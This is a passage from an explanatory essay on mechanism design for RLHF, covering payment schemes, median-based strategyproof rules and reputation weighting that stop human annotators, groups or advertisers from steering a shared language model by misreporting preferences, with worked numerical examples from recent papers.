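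The second annotator could force B by claiming it is worth $7 to her. But the first annotator would then lose $6 and the third would gain $1, so the second would pay $5 for something worth $4 to her. The first annotator can't reduce her charge by naming a lower figure, because the $5 depends only on what the others said. Her own figure determines only whether she gets A at that price.

In general, an annotator's payoff is her own value for the chosen reply, plus the others' reported value for it, minus an amount she can't affect. She therefore wants the reply with the highest total of her true value and the others' reported values. The developer picks that reply if she tells the truth, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

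### Groups that share one model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to a provider that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in the same city. Each group submits a reward model, which scores every possible output, and states how many members it has. Scores can't be negative, and each group must scale them so that the highest is 1 or so that they add up to 1. A member values a model at the average score of its outputs. The provider then looks for the model that maximises

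sum over groups of (size × average score) − divergence from the starting model

The divergence term can take several forms, including the Kullback-Leibler penalty of ordinary RLHF.

Sun and colleagues first show that, without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting its preferences. The exception is a group that likes all outputs equally, which has nothing to gain from lying. If a group likes some outputs more than others and its least favourite has a score above zero, it always gains by marking that output down a little, whatever the other groups report. (If scores must add up to 1, it also marks its favourite up.) A group whose lowest score is already zero can't do this. For smooth, strongly curved penalties, they derive a condition under which such a group can gain from some other misreport, and argue that the condition is very likely to hold. These results assume that the fine-tuned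 model still gives every output some chance of appearing.

Suppose a sales department with four members scores the polite reply 1 and the blunt one 0.5, while an engineering department with three members scores the blunt reply 1 and the polite one 0. A score of 1 is worth $1,000 to each member, the penalty is $1,000 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the starting model gives both replies equally often. If both departments are honest, the trained model gives the polite reply 27% of the time. If sales claims that the blunt reply is worth nothing to it, the share rises to 73%. Sales gains $924 and engineering loses $1,386.

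The ordinary VCG payment needs a small change here, because the provider's objective includes a penalty that is not part of any group's value. The *affine maximiser payment* counts the penalty along with the others' values:

charge = (others' value − penalty) for the best model without the group − (others' value − penalty) for the model the provider trains

If sales is honest, it pays about $270. Its presence costs engineering about $660 but also keeps the model closer to its starting point, which is worth about $390 under the objective. If sales lies, the model ends up just as far from its starting point, because 27% and 73% are equally far from the starting model's 50%. The charge therefore rises by exactly what the lie costs engineering, $1,386. Sales gains only $924 of extra value from the lie, so it would have done better to tell the truth.

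Sun and colleagues prove that this charge makes it a dominant strategy for a group to report both its scores and its size truthfully. The charge is never negative, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. An honest group also does at least as well as it would by staying out of training and using the resulting model for free.

Sun and colleagues also show that the provider has little freedom to choose a different charge. If the trained model changes smoothly with the reports, as it does with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, then a group's charges under any two payment schemes that make honesty a dominant strategy differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's report. The provider can add a fixed fee or discount, but it can't change how the charge varies with the report. Group sizes are whole numbers, which complicates the proof by leaving gaps between possible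 reports. They bridge these gaps with a group that gives every output the same score, since its size doesn't affect the model.

A truthful scheme that never pays money out to a group must therefore charge at least the affine maximiser amount. If it also guarantees that honest groups never lose by taking part, then in some cases it can charge at most slightly more than that.

The scores the provider uses may also be slightly wrong. If the errors shift each of a group's scores by at most ε, the group can gain at most 2 × size × ε, on average, by misreporting. With an error of 0.01, the sales department could gain at most $80, which might not be worth the effort of working out which false scores to report. The bound does not cover a training run that stops short of the best model for the scores it is given.

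### Tests on Llama-2

Sun and colleagues tested the charge on Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023 that is now very dated. In one game, the first group wanted a harmless assistant and the second a funny one. In the other, both groups wanted summaries of Reddit posts, but one reward model scored quality and the other scored faithfulness to the post. The groups had three and seven members, five each, or seven and three. To save computation, the researchers trained one model for each goal, blended the two in various proportions, and used the training rule to select among the blends.

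The researchers tested two misreports. A group either overstated its size or subtracted part of the other group's scores from its own, which marks down whatever the other group likes. Either could get the group a model it preferred. Once they applied the charge, reporting honestly was the group's best option in every case.

The second result was almost guaranteed, because no people or companies took part and the theorem already implies that honesty is best when the provider picks the best model from a fixed set. It is more informative that a group gains from such crude lies when there is no charge. A group can overstate its size without even knowing what the other group wants.

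In another simulation, Sun and colleagues used published scores for models that balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Three groups, with four, five and three members, each cared about one of these qualities. The table shows what happened when the four-member group, which wanted helpfulness, misstated its size.

| Size the first group claimed | Its value for the model | Its charge | What it was left with | Value to all three groups |
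|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.51 |
| True size | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| Twice the true size | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| Three times the true size | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Claiming one and a half times its true size made no difference, because the rule still picked the same model from the set.

A group loses much less from a small lie than from a large one. In another simulation, with five groups and ten outputs, one group raised the score of its favourite output and lowered that of its least favourite by the same amount. A shift of 0.001 left the group about 0.00001 worse off on average, and doubling the shift roughly quadrupled the loss. The quadratic scoring rule also penalizes small lies very lightly. Honesty is still the best strategy under the charge, but a small error in computing the charge could make small exaggerations profitable.

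### Charging for a stated probability

A developer can also charge individual annotators who report probabilities. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask each annotator to divide 100% among the possible answers according to how much she likes them. The developer then combines these reports into one and trains the model on it.

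Their example of a lie uses a rule that takes the lowest percentage anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. One annotator gives the first of two answers 60%, and everybody else gives it 20%. If she is honest, the lowest figures are 20% and 40%, which rescale to 33% and 67%. If she claims 87% for the first answer and 13% for the second, the lowest figures are 20% and 13%, which rescale to her true opinion of 60% and 40%.

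To prevent this, Park and colleagues assume that an annotator's loss is the distance between her true opinion and the combined one, for some agreed measure of distance. The developer chooses the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from all the reports, and charges each annotator

the others' total distance from the combined opinion − the smallest total distance they could have had without her

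This is the VCG payment again, with distance in place of value, and it makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

If the measure is squared distance, the combined opinion is the plain average. Suppose three annotators give the first answer 60%, 20% and 20%, and a result ten points from an annotator's real opinion costs her $1. The average is 33%, and the first annotator pays $3.56 for pulling it away from the other two. If she claims 100%, the average rises to 47%. She gains $5.33 because the result is closer to her real opinion, but her charge rises by $10.67.

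The developer can compute these charges from the reports alone, without training extra models. But the method assumes that the developer knows how much annotators mind a result they disagree with. If a ten-point error costs the first annotator $10 instead of $1, her best option is to claim 100% and pay the charge. Park and colleagues didn't test the charge in their experiments, which concerned other parts of the paper. They suggest that a government could impose it as a tax or an AI company could build it into annotators' pay.

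### Advertisers who bid over a single reply

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) describes a way to charge for influence over one reply instead of a whole model. In its example, a user asks how to learn a musical instrument online. A company that gives lessons and another that sells instruments both want the reply to mention them.

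A language model first writes a list of candidate replies after reading a short description of each advertiser. Each advertiser then scores every candidate. The platform draws one reply at random, giving each a weight of

chance that the platform's ordinary model would write it × exp(total of the advertisers' scores / τ)

and dividing by the chance that the model that wrote the list would produce it. A larger τ keeps replies closer to what the ordinary model would have said.

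Soumalias and colleagues reject the standard VCG payment because it guarantees honesty only if the platform finds the exact optimum, and the platform can't search every possible reply. They instead use a payment formula that Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987, which makes honesty a dominant strategy for any list of candidate replies, even a short one. They then subtract an offset so that an advertiser who doesn't care which candidate wins pays nothing. The result is the affine maximiser payment, computed over the list instead of over every possible reply.

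An advertiser who stays out of the auction can still be harmed, because the platform may send a reply that promotes her rival. Soumalias and colleagues show that if the platform aims for the best mix of replies, no truthful payment can guarantee every advertiser a result of zero or better. But for any given list of replies, an advertiser who bids honestly does at least as well as if she had stayed out.

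They simulated 50 user questions with two invented advertisers each, and ran every question 25 times on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Twenty candidates came close to their estimate of the best mix and took roughly as much computation as five ordinary replies. On average, the advertisers gained from taking part even after paying. But users take no part in the auction, and the platform protects their interests only by keeping replies close to those of its ordinary model.

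### One extra training run for each participant

Calculating a charge takes little compute when the choice is among twenty candidate replies, but a lot when the choice is a whole model. To find out how much worse off the others are because of a group, the provider has to know which model it would have trained without that group, so charging ten groups takes ten extra training runs. OpenAI would have needed about 40 extra runs to charge each of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors this way.

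One of the two shortcuts Sun and colleagues offer uses the copies of a model that developers usually save during training. The provider picks the saved copy that would have suited the others best and treats it as the model they would have had without the group's report. This needs no extra training and keeps charges from going negative. But the saved copies also depend on the group's report, so honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed. Sun and colleagues think this dependence is too complicated for a group to exploit in practice, but they don't test this.

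The second shortcut is to do a shorter training run for each group that leaves that group out. The group can't influence this run, so it still has no reason to lie. But its charge can become negative, because the fully trained model may serve the others better than the one from the shorter run. The provider then has to pay the group.

Both shortcuts approximate what would have happened without the group, but the final model can also fall short of the best one, because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't find the exact optimum. Soumalias and colleagues' objection to VCG therefore applies here too. A group might report falsely to steer training towards a model that is better for it, without being charged more. The provider can avoid this by choosing among models fixed before anyone reported, much as Sun and colleagues did in their Llama-2 tests, but the best model may not be among them.

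### Collusion and false accounts

The VCG payment removes each annotator's incentive to lie individually, but annotators can still gain by lying together. In the opening example, suppose the second and third annotators agree that each will claim B is worth $7. B now wins by $14 to $6. It would still win if either one were removed, so neither pays anything. Together they gain $5, and the first annotator loses the reply that was worth $6 to her.

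The second annotator doesn't need a partner if she can open another account. If she claims $7 on each account, she gets B for free, whereas the same lie cost her $5 when she used only one. Charging for influence is therefore risky on a crowd-work platform where the developer can't tell who is behind an account. This is less of a concern when the annotators are departments of a company, because the company knows how many departments it has.

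The developer can return the money to annotators only in amounts that don't depend on the recipient's own report. If it gave the first annotator's $5 to the other two as compensation for their losses, they would have a reason to exaggerate those losses.

### Values in dollars

All of these charges assume that participants can put a money value on how a model behaves. Advertisers already do something like this. But in Soumalias and colleagues' simulations, an advertiser's score for a reply is the logarithm of how many times more likely her own model is to write it than the platform's model is. The score shows which replies she prefers but not what each is worth to her in money, so someone has to supply the conversion.

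Sun and colleagues' game uses the same conversion from score to money for every member of every group. Suppose the sales department has a larger budget, so that a score of 1 is worth $2,000 to each member instead of $1,000. The department then does best by claiming eight members instead of four.

If the developer lets people state their own dollar values, they no longer have that reason to lie, but the rich get more influence. In the college admissions chatbot example, mentioning the grant gave 20 units of benefit to each of 20 poorer students and took one unit from each of 80 richer students. A VCG payment lets the poorer students say how much they stand to gain, but only in dollars. If a unit of benefit is worth $10 to a richer student and $1 to a poorer one, the richer students bid a total of $800 against mentioning the grant and the poorer students bid $400 for it. The chatbot therefore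 doesn't mention the grant, although mentioning it would benefit students on average.

This matters less when the participants are firms, because their stakes are often financial already. A department's charge also has to come out of money it would otherwise keep. If head office refunds the charge, the department has no more reason to be honest than it would without one.

### Who would pay to annotate

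Hired annotators expect to earn money, so instead of billing them, the developer can pay a flat wage and deduct the charge from it. The wage doesn't affect their reason to be honest because it is the same whatever they report. The deductions would also be small. In the squared-distance example, the annotator who reported 60% paid $3.56 when two others reported 20%. If ninety-nine others reported 20%, she would pay about 16 cents.

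A larger problem is that the charge falls on people who disagree with the rest. Someone whose opinion matches the average of the others pays nothing, while someone with an unusual opinion pays for stating it honestly. This may be fair between companies competing to shape a shared model, but it is harder to defend when a developer has recruited a representative sample of the public because it wants to hear from minorities.

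The charge also gives no reason to read the material to an annotator who doesn't care about the model and wants only to keep her deduction low. Under Park and colleagues' rule, she does this by submitting her guess of the other reports' average, so the charge works like a payment for agreement.

VCG payments also don't suit questions of fact, since they rely on people reporting only what they want. Soumalias and colleagues mention later work by Dirk Bergemann and colleagues on auctions in which bidders report both their preferences and what they know. That work identifies conditions under which bidders will be honest about both, but doesn't offer a practical design.

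Charging for influence suits a small group of departments, hospitals or firms that share a model, know what they want from it and can't easily add fake members. Hired annotators are usually numerous and hard to identify, and may have little stake in the model. If some do have a stake, a developer could instead use a training rule that reduces what they gain by exaggerating, such as taking the median report rather than the average.

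## Limiting influence without payments

Suppose again that annotators say how blunt the chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. This time there are five annotators, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. If the developer trains the chatbot to the average, which is 5, the annotator who wants a 6 can raise it to 5.8 by answering 10. If the developer instead uses the median, or middle answer, which is 4, she gains nothing by answering 10, because her answer was already above the median. She can change the median only by answering less than 4, which lowers it.

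The median is therefore strategyproof, and it needs no payments. It requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each annotator has an ideal result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median stays strategyproof if the developer adds fixed answers of its own, for example to tilt the result towards politeness. Any strategyproof rule that treats all annotators alike and depends only on their ideal results must take this form.

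*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses an older result that helps explain why the median works. In the paper's setting, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each annotator her favorite result from a menu that depends only on the other annotators' reports. In the example, the other four answers are 2, 3, 4 and 10. Under the median, the annotator who wants a 6 can get anything from 3 to 4, and an honest answer gets her the 4. Under the average, she can get anything from 3.8 to 5.8, but an honest answer gets her only 5.

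### Three or more outcomes

Most choices about a chatbot don't lie along a single scale, which makes strategyproof rules very hard to find. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that when at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule for picking one is a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets her favourite.

This theorem doesn't apply to the median because single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings. For example, nobody whose ideal is 3 prefers 10 to 4. It also doesn't apply to a majority vote between two replies, because there are only two outcomes.

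Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. Any strategyproof rule of this kind must choose at random among simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either only one voter's report counts or only two particular outcomes can win. A developer could therefore pick one annotator at random and use her favourite reply, or pick two replies at random and hold a majority vote between them. Neither method is designed to find a compromise that everybody would like almost as much as their favourite.

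### Fitting a function to people's answers

Machine learning researchers studied this problem before RLHF. In work first presented in 2008, Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia considered a learner that fits a function to numbers supplied by people who disagree. The usual method minimises the squared errors, which works like an average, so people can pull the function towards their own view by exaggerating. Minimising the absolute errors instead works like a median and, under mild assumptions, gives people no reason to lie if each of them cares about only one data point.

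People who supply several data points can still gain by lying. Suppose one person's true answers to three questions are 8, 8 and 2, another person answers 2 to two other questions, and the learner must choose a single number for all five. If the first person answers truthfully, the median is 2, which misses her answers by a total of 12. If she answers 8 every time, the median becomes 8, which misses her true answers by a total of only 6.

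Dekel and his co-authors solve this by replacing each person's answers with the function that fits them best before combining everyone's answers. In this example, the learner itself changes the first person's answers to 8, 8 and 8, so she gains nothing by lying. But the total error for both people is 18, while choosing 2 would have kept it to 12. Dekel and his co-authors proved that for single numbers and for straight lines through the origin, this method's total error is never more than three times the smallest possible.

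In 2018, Yiling Chen, Chara Podimata, Procaccia and Nisarg Shah found strategyproof ways to fit a linear function with any number of input variables. Even groups can't manipulate these methods if each person supplies one data point and cares only about the prediction at that point. But RLHF annotators usually supply comparisons, from which the developer has to infer how much the annotators care about each quality of an answer.

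### How one false report changes the model

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features, such as how brief or polite it is. An annotator's reward for an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight she gives it.

Their simplest example has two annotators and two features, which we can call brevity and politeness. The first annotator cares only about brevity, so her weights are (1, 0). The second cares only about politeness, so his are (0, 1). Reply A has features (1/2, 1/2), while reply B is briefer but has no politeness, with features (3/4, 0).

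| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first annotator | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Value to the second annotator | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Average if the first annotator claims (1, −1) | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If both annotators are honest, a developer who maximises their average value picks reply A. But the first annotator can claim the weights (1, −1), as if she disliked politeness, and the developer then picks reply B. Her value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true average falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she supports this claim by picking B over A 68% of the time, instead of the 56% that her true weights would give.

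Changing what the developer maximises doesn't necessarily help. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, trains the model that is best for whichever annotator is worst off. Suppose the second annotator's weights are (1/2, 1/2). If both annotators are honest, this method also picks reply A, because A is worth 1/2 to each of them and reply B is worth only 3/8 to the second. If the first annotator again claims to dislike politeness, reply A appears to be worth nothing to her. She then appears to be the worst off under A, so the method picks reply B.

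Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single liar can destroy almost all of a model's value. Suppose nine annotators each value reply A at 0.11 and reply B at 0, while a tenth values A at 0 and B at 0.01. Reply B also has a great deal of a feature that nobody cares about. The tenth annotator claims to care about this feature as strongly as the method allows, which makes B look slightly better than A. The developer switches to B, and the total value falls from about 1 to 0.01.

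### What strategyproofness can cost

Preventing these lies completely can also make the trained model worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof training method can do k times worse than the best *policy*, or way for the model to behave.

The proof turns an election into a training problem by making each candidate an answer with its own feature, so that annotators can rank the answers in any order. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule is either a dictatorship or can choose at most two of the answers. In the second case, it fails when every annotator prefers some other answer.

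A dictatorship can pick an answer with far less total value than the alternative. Suppose one of ten annotators is the dictator and values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, which is worth 1 in total, although B is worth 9.99.

The result also holds for methods that use chance. Suppose each of the ten annotators has a different favourite style, which she values at 1 and the others value at 0, and all ten value a plain style at 0.99. If the developer picks an annotator at random and uses her favourite style, the total value is always 1, while the plain style would give 9.9. The developer could instead pick two styles at random and have the annotators vote between them, but if there are hundreds of styles, the plain one will rarely be one of the two.

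"Worst case" here means that such preferences are possible, not that real annotators are likely to have them, so the theorem doesn't imply that a developer with 40 annotators should expect to lose 97.5% of its model's value. The proof also uses answers that have no features in common, so the developer can't use annotators' opinions of one answer to predict how they would value another. The theorem covers only methods that eliminate every gain from lying, however small.

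### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that allows a small gain from lying and assumes more about the answers. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's choices most likely. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately, using only her own comparisons.
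2. Around each estimate, mark out the region of weights that her comparisons can't rule out. The more comparisons she makes, the smaller this region is.
3. Take one set of weights from each annotator's region and find the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible selection to get a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the average reward it would earn under the least favourable of these medians.
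5. Train the policy with the highest score.

The method assumes that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. If we plot the average features of every possible policy, the points must fill a *hyperrectangle*, a box with one dimension for each feature. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative weight.

If the developer knew every annotator's weights exactly, the method would be a majority vote on whether to raise or lower each feature. An annotator who likes politeness could change the result only by claiming to dislike it, so honesty would be a dominant strategy.

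In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, which leaves some room for exaggeration. Suppose politeness can range from −1 to 1 and three annotators give it weights of 0.8, 0.05 and −0.6, but the developer knows each weight only to within 0.1. If its estimates are right, the median could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. The developer can't tell whether the median annotator likes politeness, so it cautiously leaves politeness at 0. If the median annotator exaggerates her weight to 0.3, the whole range of possible medians is positive, and the developer raises politeness to 1. But she gains only 0.05, because the developer is unsure of the sign of her weight only when that weight is small.

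The general guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each of them makes. The coverage term, κ, measures how poorly her comparisons pin down the value to her of the policies that the developer might train. If none of her pairs differ in politeness, for example, the developer can't estimate how much she cares about it and the guarantee is useless. She can't affect κ herself, because the developer chooses the pairs.

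The bound is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each annotator. The developer therefore needs four times as many comparisons per annotator to halve the bound, and a short list of features to keep it small. With 800 comparisons per annotator, √(d/n) is 0.14 for 15 features but 2.3 for 4,096, the number of values Llama-2 7B uses to represent each piece of text internally. The constant that multiplies √(d/n) also grows quickly with the range of possible rewards.

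Annotators who exaggerate needn't make the result worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that an annotator has no reason to misstate whether she likes or dislikes a feature, only how strongly. Exaggeration makes it easier for the developer to tell whether each weight is positive or negative, and the same guarantee on social welfare still holds.

### When features depend on one another

The hyperrectangle assumption is demanding because it requires that a chatbot be able to write an answer that is both as brief as possible and as thorough as possible. If improving one feature means giving up some of another, the size of each median weight matters as well as its sign, and annotators can gain by exaggerating even if the developer knows everyone's weights exactly.

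Suppose three annotators must choose between replies A and B from the earlier example, with features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0).

| | Weight on brevity | Weight on politeness | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Third annotator | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Median weights | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
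| Median weights if the first claims not to value politeness | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If everyone is honest, reply A scores higher under the median weights. The first annotator slightly prefers reply B, and she can get it by claiming that politeness is worth nothing to her. The total value then falls from 1.7 to 1.5.

The result can also depend on how the developer defines the features. Suppose one annotator's weights for brevity and politeness are (1, 0), another's are (0, 1) and a third's are (−1, −1). Both medians are zero, so the developer would not train the model to raise or lower either feature. But if the developer described the same answers by the sum of the two features and the difference between them, the annotators' weights on the sum would be 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The median would be 0.5, and the developer would train the model to be both briefer and more polite, even though the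 annotators' preferences had not changed.

If a developer isn't sure that these assumptions hold, it could have a computer search for profitable lies. But the search can miss the most profitable ones. An and Du describe this problem in auctions designed by machine learning, where an auction that seems safe during training may be easy to exploit when somebody searches harder.

### When the median differs from the average

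The second guarantee limits how far the trained policy falls short of the best one for social welfare:

loss ≤ constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ\* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ\* is a coverage term that concerns only the best policy. The first part of the bound comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second part comes from estimating each annotator's weights, and it grows with the number of annotators. If a developer doubled the number of annotators, each would have to provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, so the total would be eight times as large.

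The proof of the first part treats annotators' weights as independent draws from a single population and includes the claim that the median of many draws is close to their average. This is true if the population is symmetric but can fail otherwise. In the college admissions example, the average student gains 3.2 units from mentioning the grant, but the median student loses one. A sample of a million students with the same mix of rich and poor would have almost exactly the same average and median, so recruiting more annotators doesn't narrow the gap.

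The claim that the method approaches the best policy therefore requires tastes to be roughly symmetric around the average. This is a serious limitation, because developers often want to protect small groups who care much more than everybody else. The median discards the strength of people's preferences, even when they report it truthfully, because strength is what they would lie about. A VCG charge does take strength into account, but measures it in money.

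Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their guarantees to models that make a sequence of decisions. The abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper reports theorems and mentions no experiments. The method's performance on a real language model would depend on how many features it needs and how far those features constrain one another, and the theorems don't determine either.

### Voting on each question, or following a random annotator

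Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, but they don't need the features to be independent. In their model, the system repeatedly chooses between two given options, and the developer settles each choice by a vote. An annotator's total value is the sum of what she gets from all the choices. Since each vote affects only one choice, voting for the option she likes less can't help her. She also can't express a stronger preference than anyone else.

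In one version, the system picks each option in proportion to the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of them prefer the polite reply, it picks that reply 70% of the time. On average, this has the same effect as drawing an annotator at random for each question and following her preference, a method called *random dictatorship*. A single model can give each annotator the same average value as this lottery does, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, although it may answer some questions differently.

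The same analysis shows that if the pairs annotators compare are typical of the choices the model will later face, a model trained with ordinary RLHF is worth as much to each annotator as a system that answers every question by copying a randomly drawn annotator's choice. RLHF would then be strategyproof if annotators always picked the option they preferred, because they would have no way to exaggerate their preferences. Real choices are less consistent, so an annotator can still gain by picking her favourite every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a limit on how much this matters when choices are nearly consistent.

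Lying did help the forty annotators in the earlier Borda count example, who made the blunt reply win by pretending to prefer the joke to the polite reply. It worked because the chatbot in that example always gives the reply with the highest score. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the chatbot often has to choose between the polite reply and the joke, so the same lie would get the annotators more jokes and leave them worse off overall. A chatbot that can write any answer and is trained to get high scores more closely resembles the one in the Borda example.

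Random dictatorship can also be arbitrarily many times worse than the best policy when value is measured relative to tossing a coin between the two options, as Wojtowicz and colleagues measure it. It does worst when a small group strongly prefers one option and a large majority weakly prefers the other, as in the college admissions example.

They then calculated the loss using people's choices in four earlier studies, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total value in each case. In the language model data, which came from 2,387 annotators, random dictatorship left some people worse off than a coin toss would have, but so did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total value.

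These figures suggest that the worst case may be uncommon, at least for questions like these. They measure how much a developer would lose if annotators answered honestly, but not whether annotators would. The method also requires the developer to use each annotator's estimated weights to predict how she would vote on questions she has never seen. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave out the effect of errors in these estimates. They also warn that their guarantees hold only approximately if training changes the model's internal features, as fine-tuning a language model usually does.

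### Groups and extra accounts

When annotators answer on a single scale, taking the median instead of the average prevents any group of them from manipulating the result in a way that benefits all of its members. It also keeps the result within the range of the honest answers, as long as fewer than half of the annotators lie.

When there are several features, annotators can trade votes. Suppose brevity and politeness can each range from −1 to 1. One annotator has weights of (5, −1), a second has (−1, 5) and a third has (−1, −1). Two of the three oppose each feature, so honest voting sets both to −1, which gives the first two annotators −4 each. If each of them also votes for the feature the other cares about, both features rise to 1 and they get 4 each.

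This bargain raises the total value from −6 to 6, because it lets the first two annotators show how strongly they feel. But if the third annotator's weights were (−10, −10), the same bargain would lower the total from 12 to −12. The first two also have a reason to cheat each other. If the first breaks her promise while the second keeps his, she gets 6 instead of 4. Vote trading is therefore more likely when somebody, such as an employer who has placed several people among the annotators, can check their reports.

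Extra accounts are a simpler way to manipulate the result. In the example with five answers, the annotator who wants a 6 could open two more accounts and report her true preference, 6, on all three. The seven answers would then be 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, and the median would be 6.

### Giving accurate annotators more influence

A developer could give more influence to annotators who have been right in the past, instead of limiting everyone's influence equally. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies a developer that collects reports in rounds, for example once a week. For each pair of answers, every annotator states the probability that the first is better. The developer takes a weighted average of these probabilities, trains the model on it, and then learns from customers which answer they preferred.

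All annotators start with the same weight. After each round, the developer updates the weights by the rule

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where the error is the difference between the annotator's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and α controls how fast the weights change. Hao and Duan assume that each annotator wants the largest possible total weight over all rounds. Honesty is then her best strategy, for the same reason as under the quadratic scoring rule. The difference is that the developer pays her in influence instead of money.

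The developer's *regret* here is how much larger its squared error is than that of the best single annotator, added up over all rounds. A plain average keeps giving poor annotators the same weight, so its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Under the new rule, regret grows no faster than √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on regret per round.

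With five annotators and 100 rounds, the formula sets α at about 0.12. If one annotator's average squared error is 0.1 and another's is 0.3, the first ends up with about twelve times the weight of the second.

Hao and Duan tested the rule on summaries of Reddit posts, but no real annotators took part because they generated both the annotators' preferences and the customers' verdicts at random. The developer's regret per round fell towards zero under their rule and stayed well above zero under the average and the median. The simulation confirms that the rule finds accurate annotators when some are more accurate than others.

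Hao and Duan also argue that the median is not truthful, which seems to contradict Moulin, but they assume annotators want something different. In Moulin's setting, an annotator cares about how close the result is to her ideal, whereas in theirs she wants the developer to select her own report, so she tries to guess where the middle will be. They conclude that everybody's reports would converge on some arbitrary number. An annotator who only wants a blunter chatbot has no such reason to lie, since she doesn't care whose report the developer uses.

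Updating the weights also requires an outcome to compare the reports with. Customers' choices can be that outcome when annotators are asked what customers will prefer, but not when they are asked what they themselves prefer. Payments for accuracy have the same limitation. Suppose an annotator prefers the blunt reply and 80% of customers prefer the polite one. If she reports her own taste by giving the polite reply a probability of 0, her expected squared error is 0.8. If she reports 0.8, it is 0.16. To keep her influence, she has to predict the majority's preference instead of reporting her own.

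Even for questions with a known outcome, an annotator with a stake in the model may build up weight by answering honestly about things that don't matter to her, then lie about the few that do. Suppose each round has 50 pairs, α is 0.12, and she reports 1 instead of her real belief of 0.6 on one pair. Her average squared error rises by about 0.003, which reduces her weight by roughly 0.04%. In the final round, even that loss doesn't matter to her, because there are no later rounds in which she could use the weight.

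## Whether bad labels come from carelessness or from steering

Charging annotators for influence requires extra training runs, and a strategyproof training rule can produce a worse model. A developer has reason to accept these drawbacks only if annotators try to steer the model. If they are just tired or bored, it is cheaper to use ordinary quality control, such as testing their work and paying more when it is good.

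Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that annotators mean no harm and that bad labels come from exhaustion, lack of expertise and the wish to save effort. They contrast these annotators with Hao and Duan's, who misreport to shift the result toward their own preferences.

Hired annotators have a stronger incentive to be careless than to steer the model. Companies usually pay by the task, and developers pool millions of labels from many sources. If an annotator would pay $100 for a blunter chatbot and provides one label in a million, lying on that label gains her about a hundredth of a cent. Skipping two minutes of reading saves her time worth 50 cents, 5,000 times as much. She also may not know which model her labels will train, and she can't see afterwards whether they changed anything.

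There is also some evidence of carelessness. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Since a random click is wrong only half the time, about 40% of the labels would have to be random clicks to produce that much noise by themselves. The real share is probably lower, because some of the "noise" must be honest disagreement. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a worker who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the labelling platform Outlier and complained that others there tried to cheat the system. This is only an anecdote, but the cheating it describes was for pay.

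### A bonus for careful work

Both papers study contracts that reward effort. In the simplest contract, the developer pays every annotator a base wage and adds a bonus for those who do well enough on gold questions, which are hidden items with known answers.

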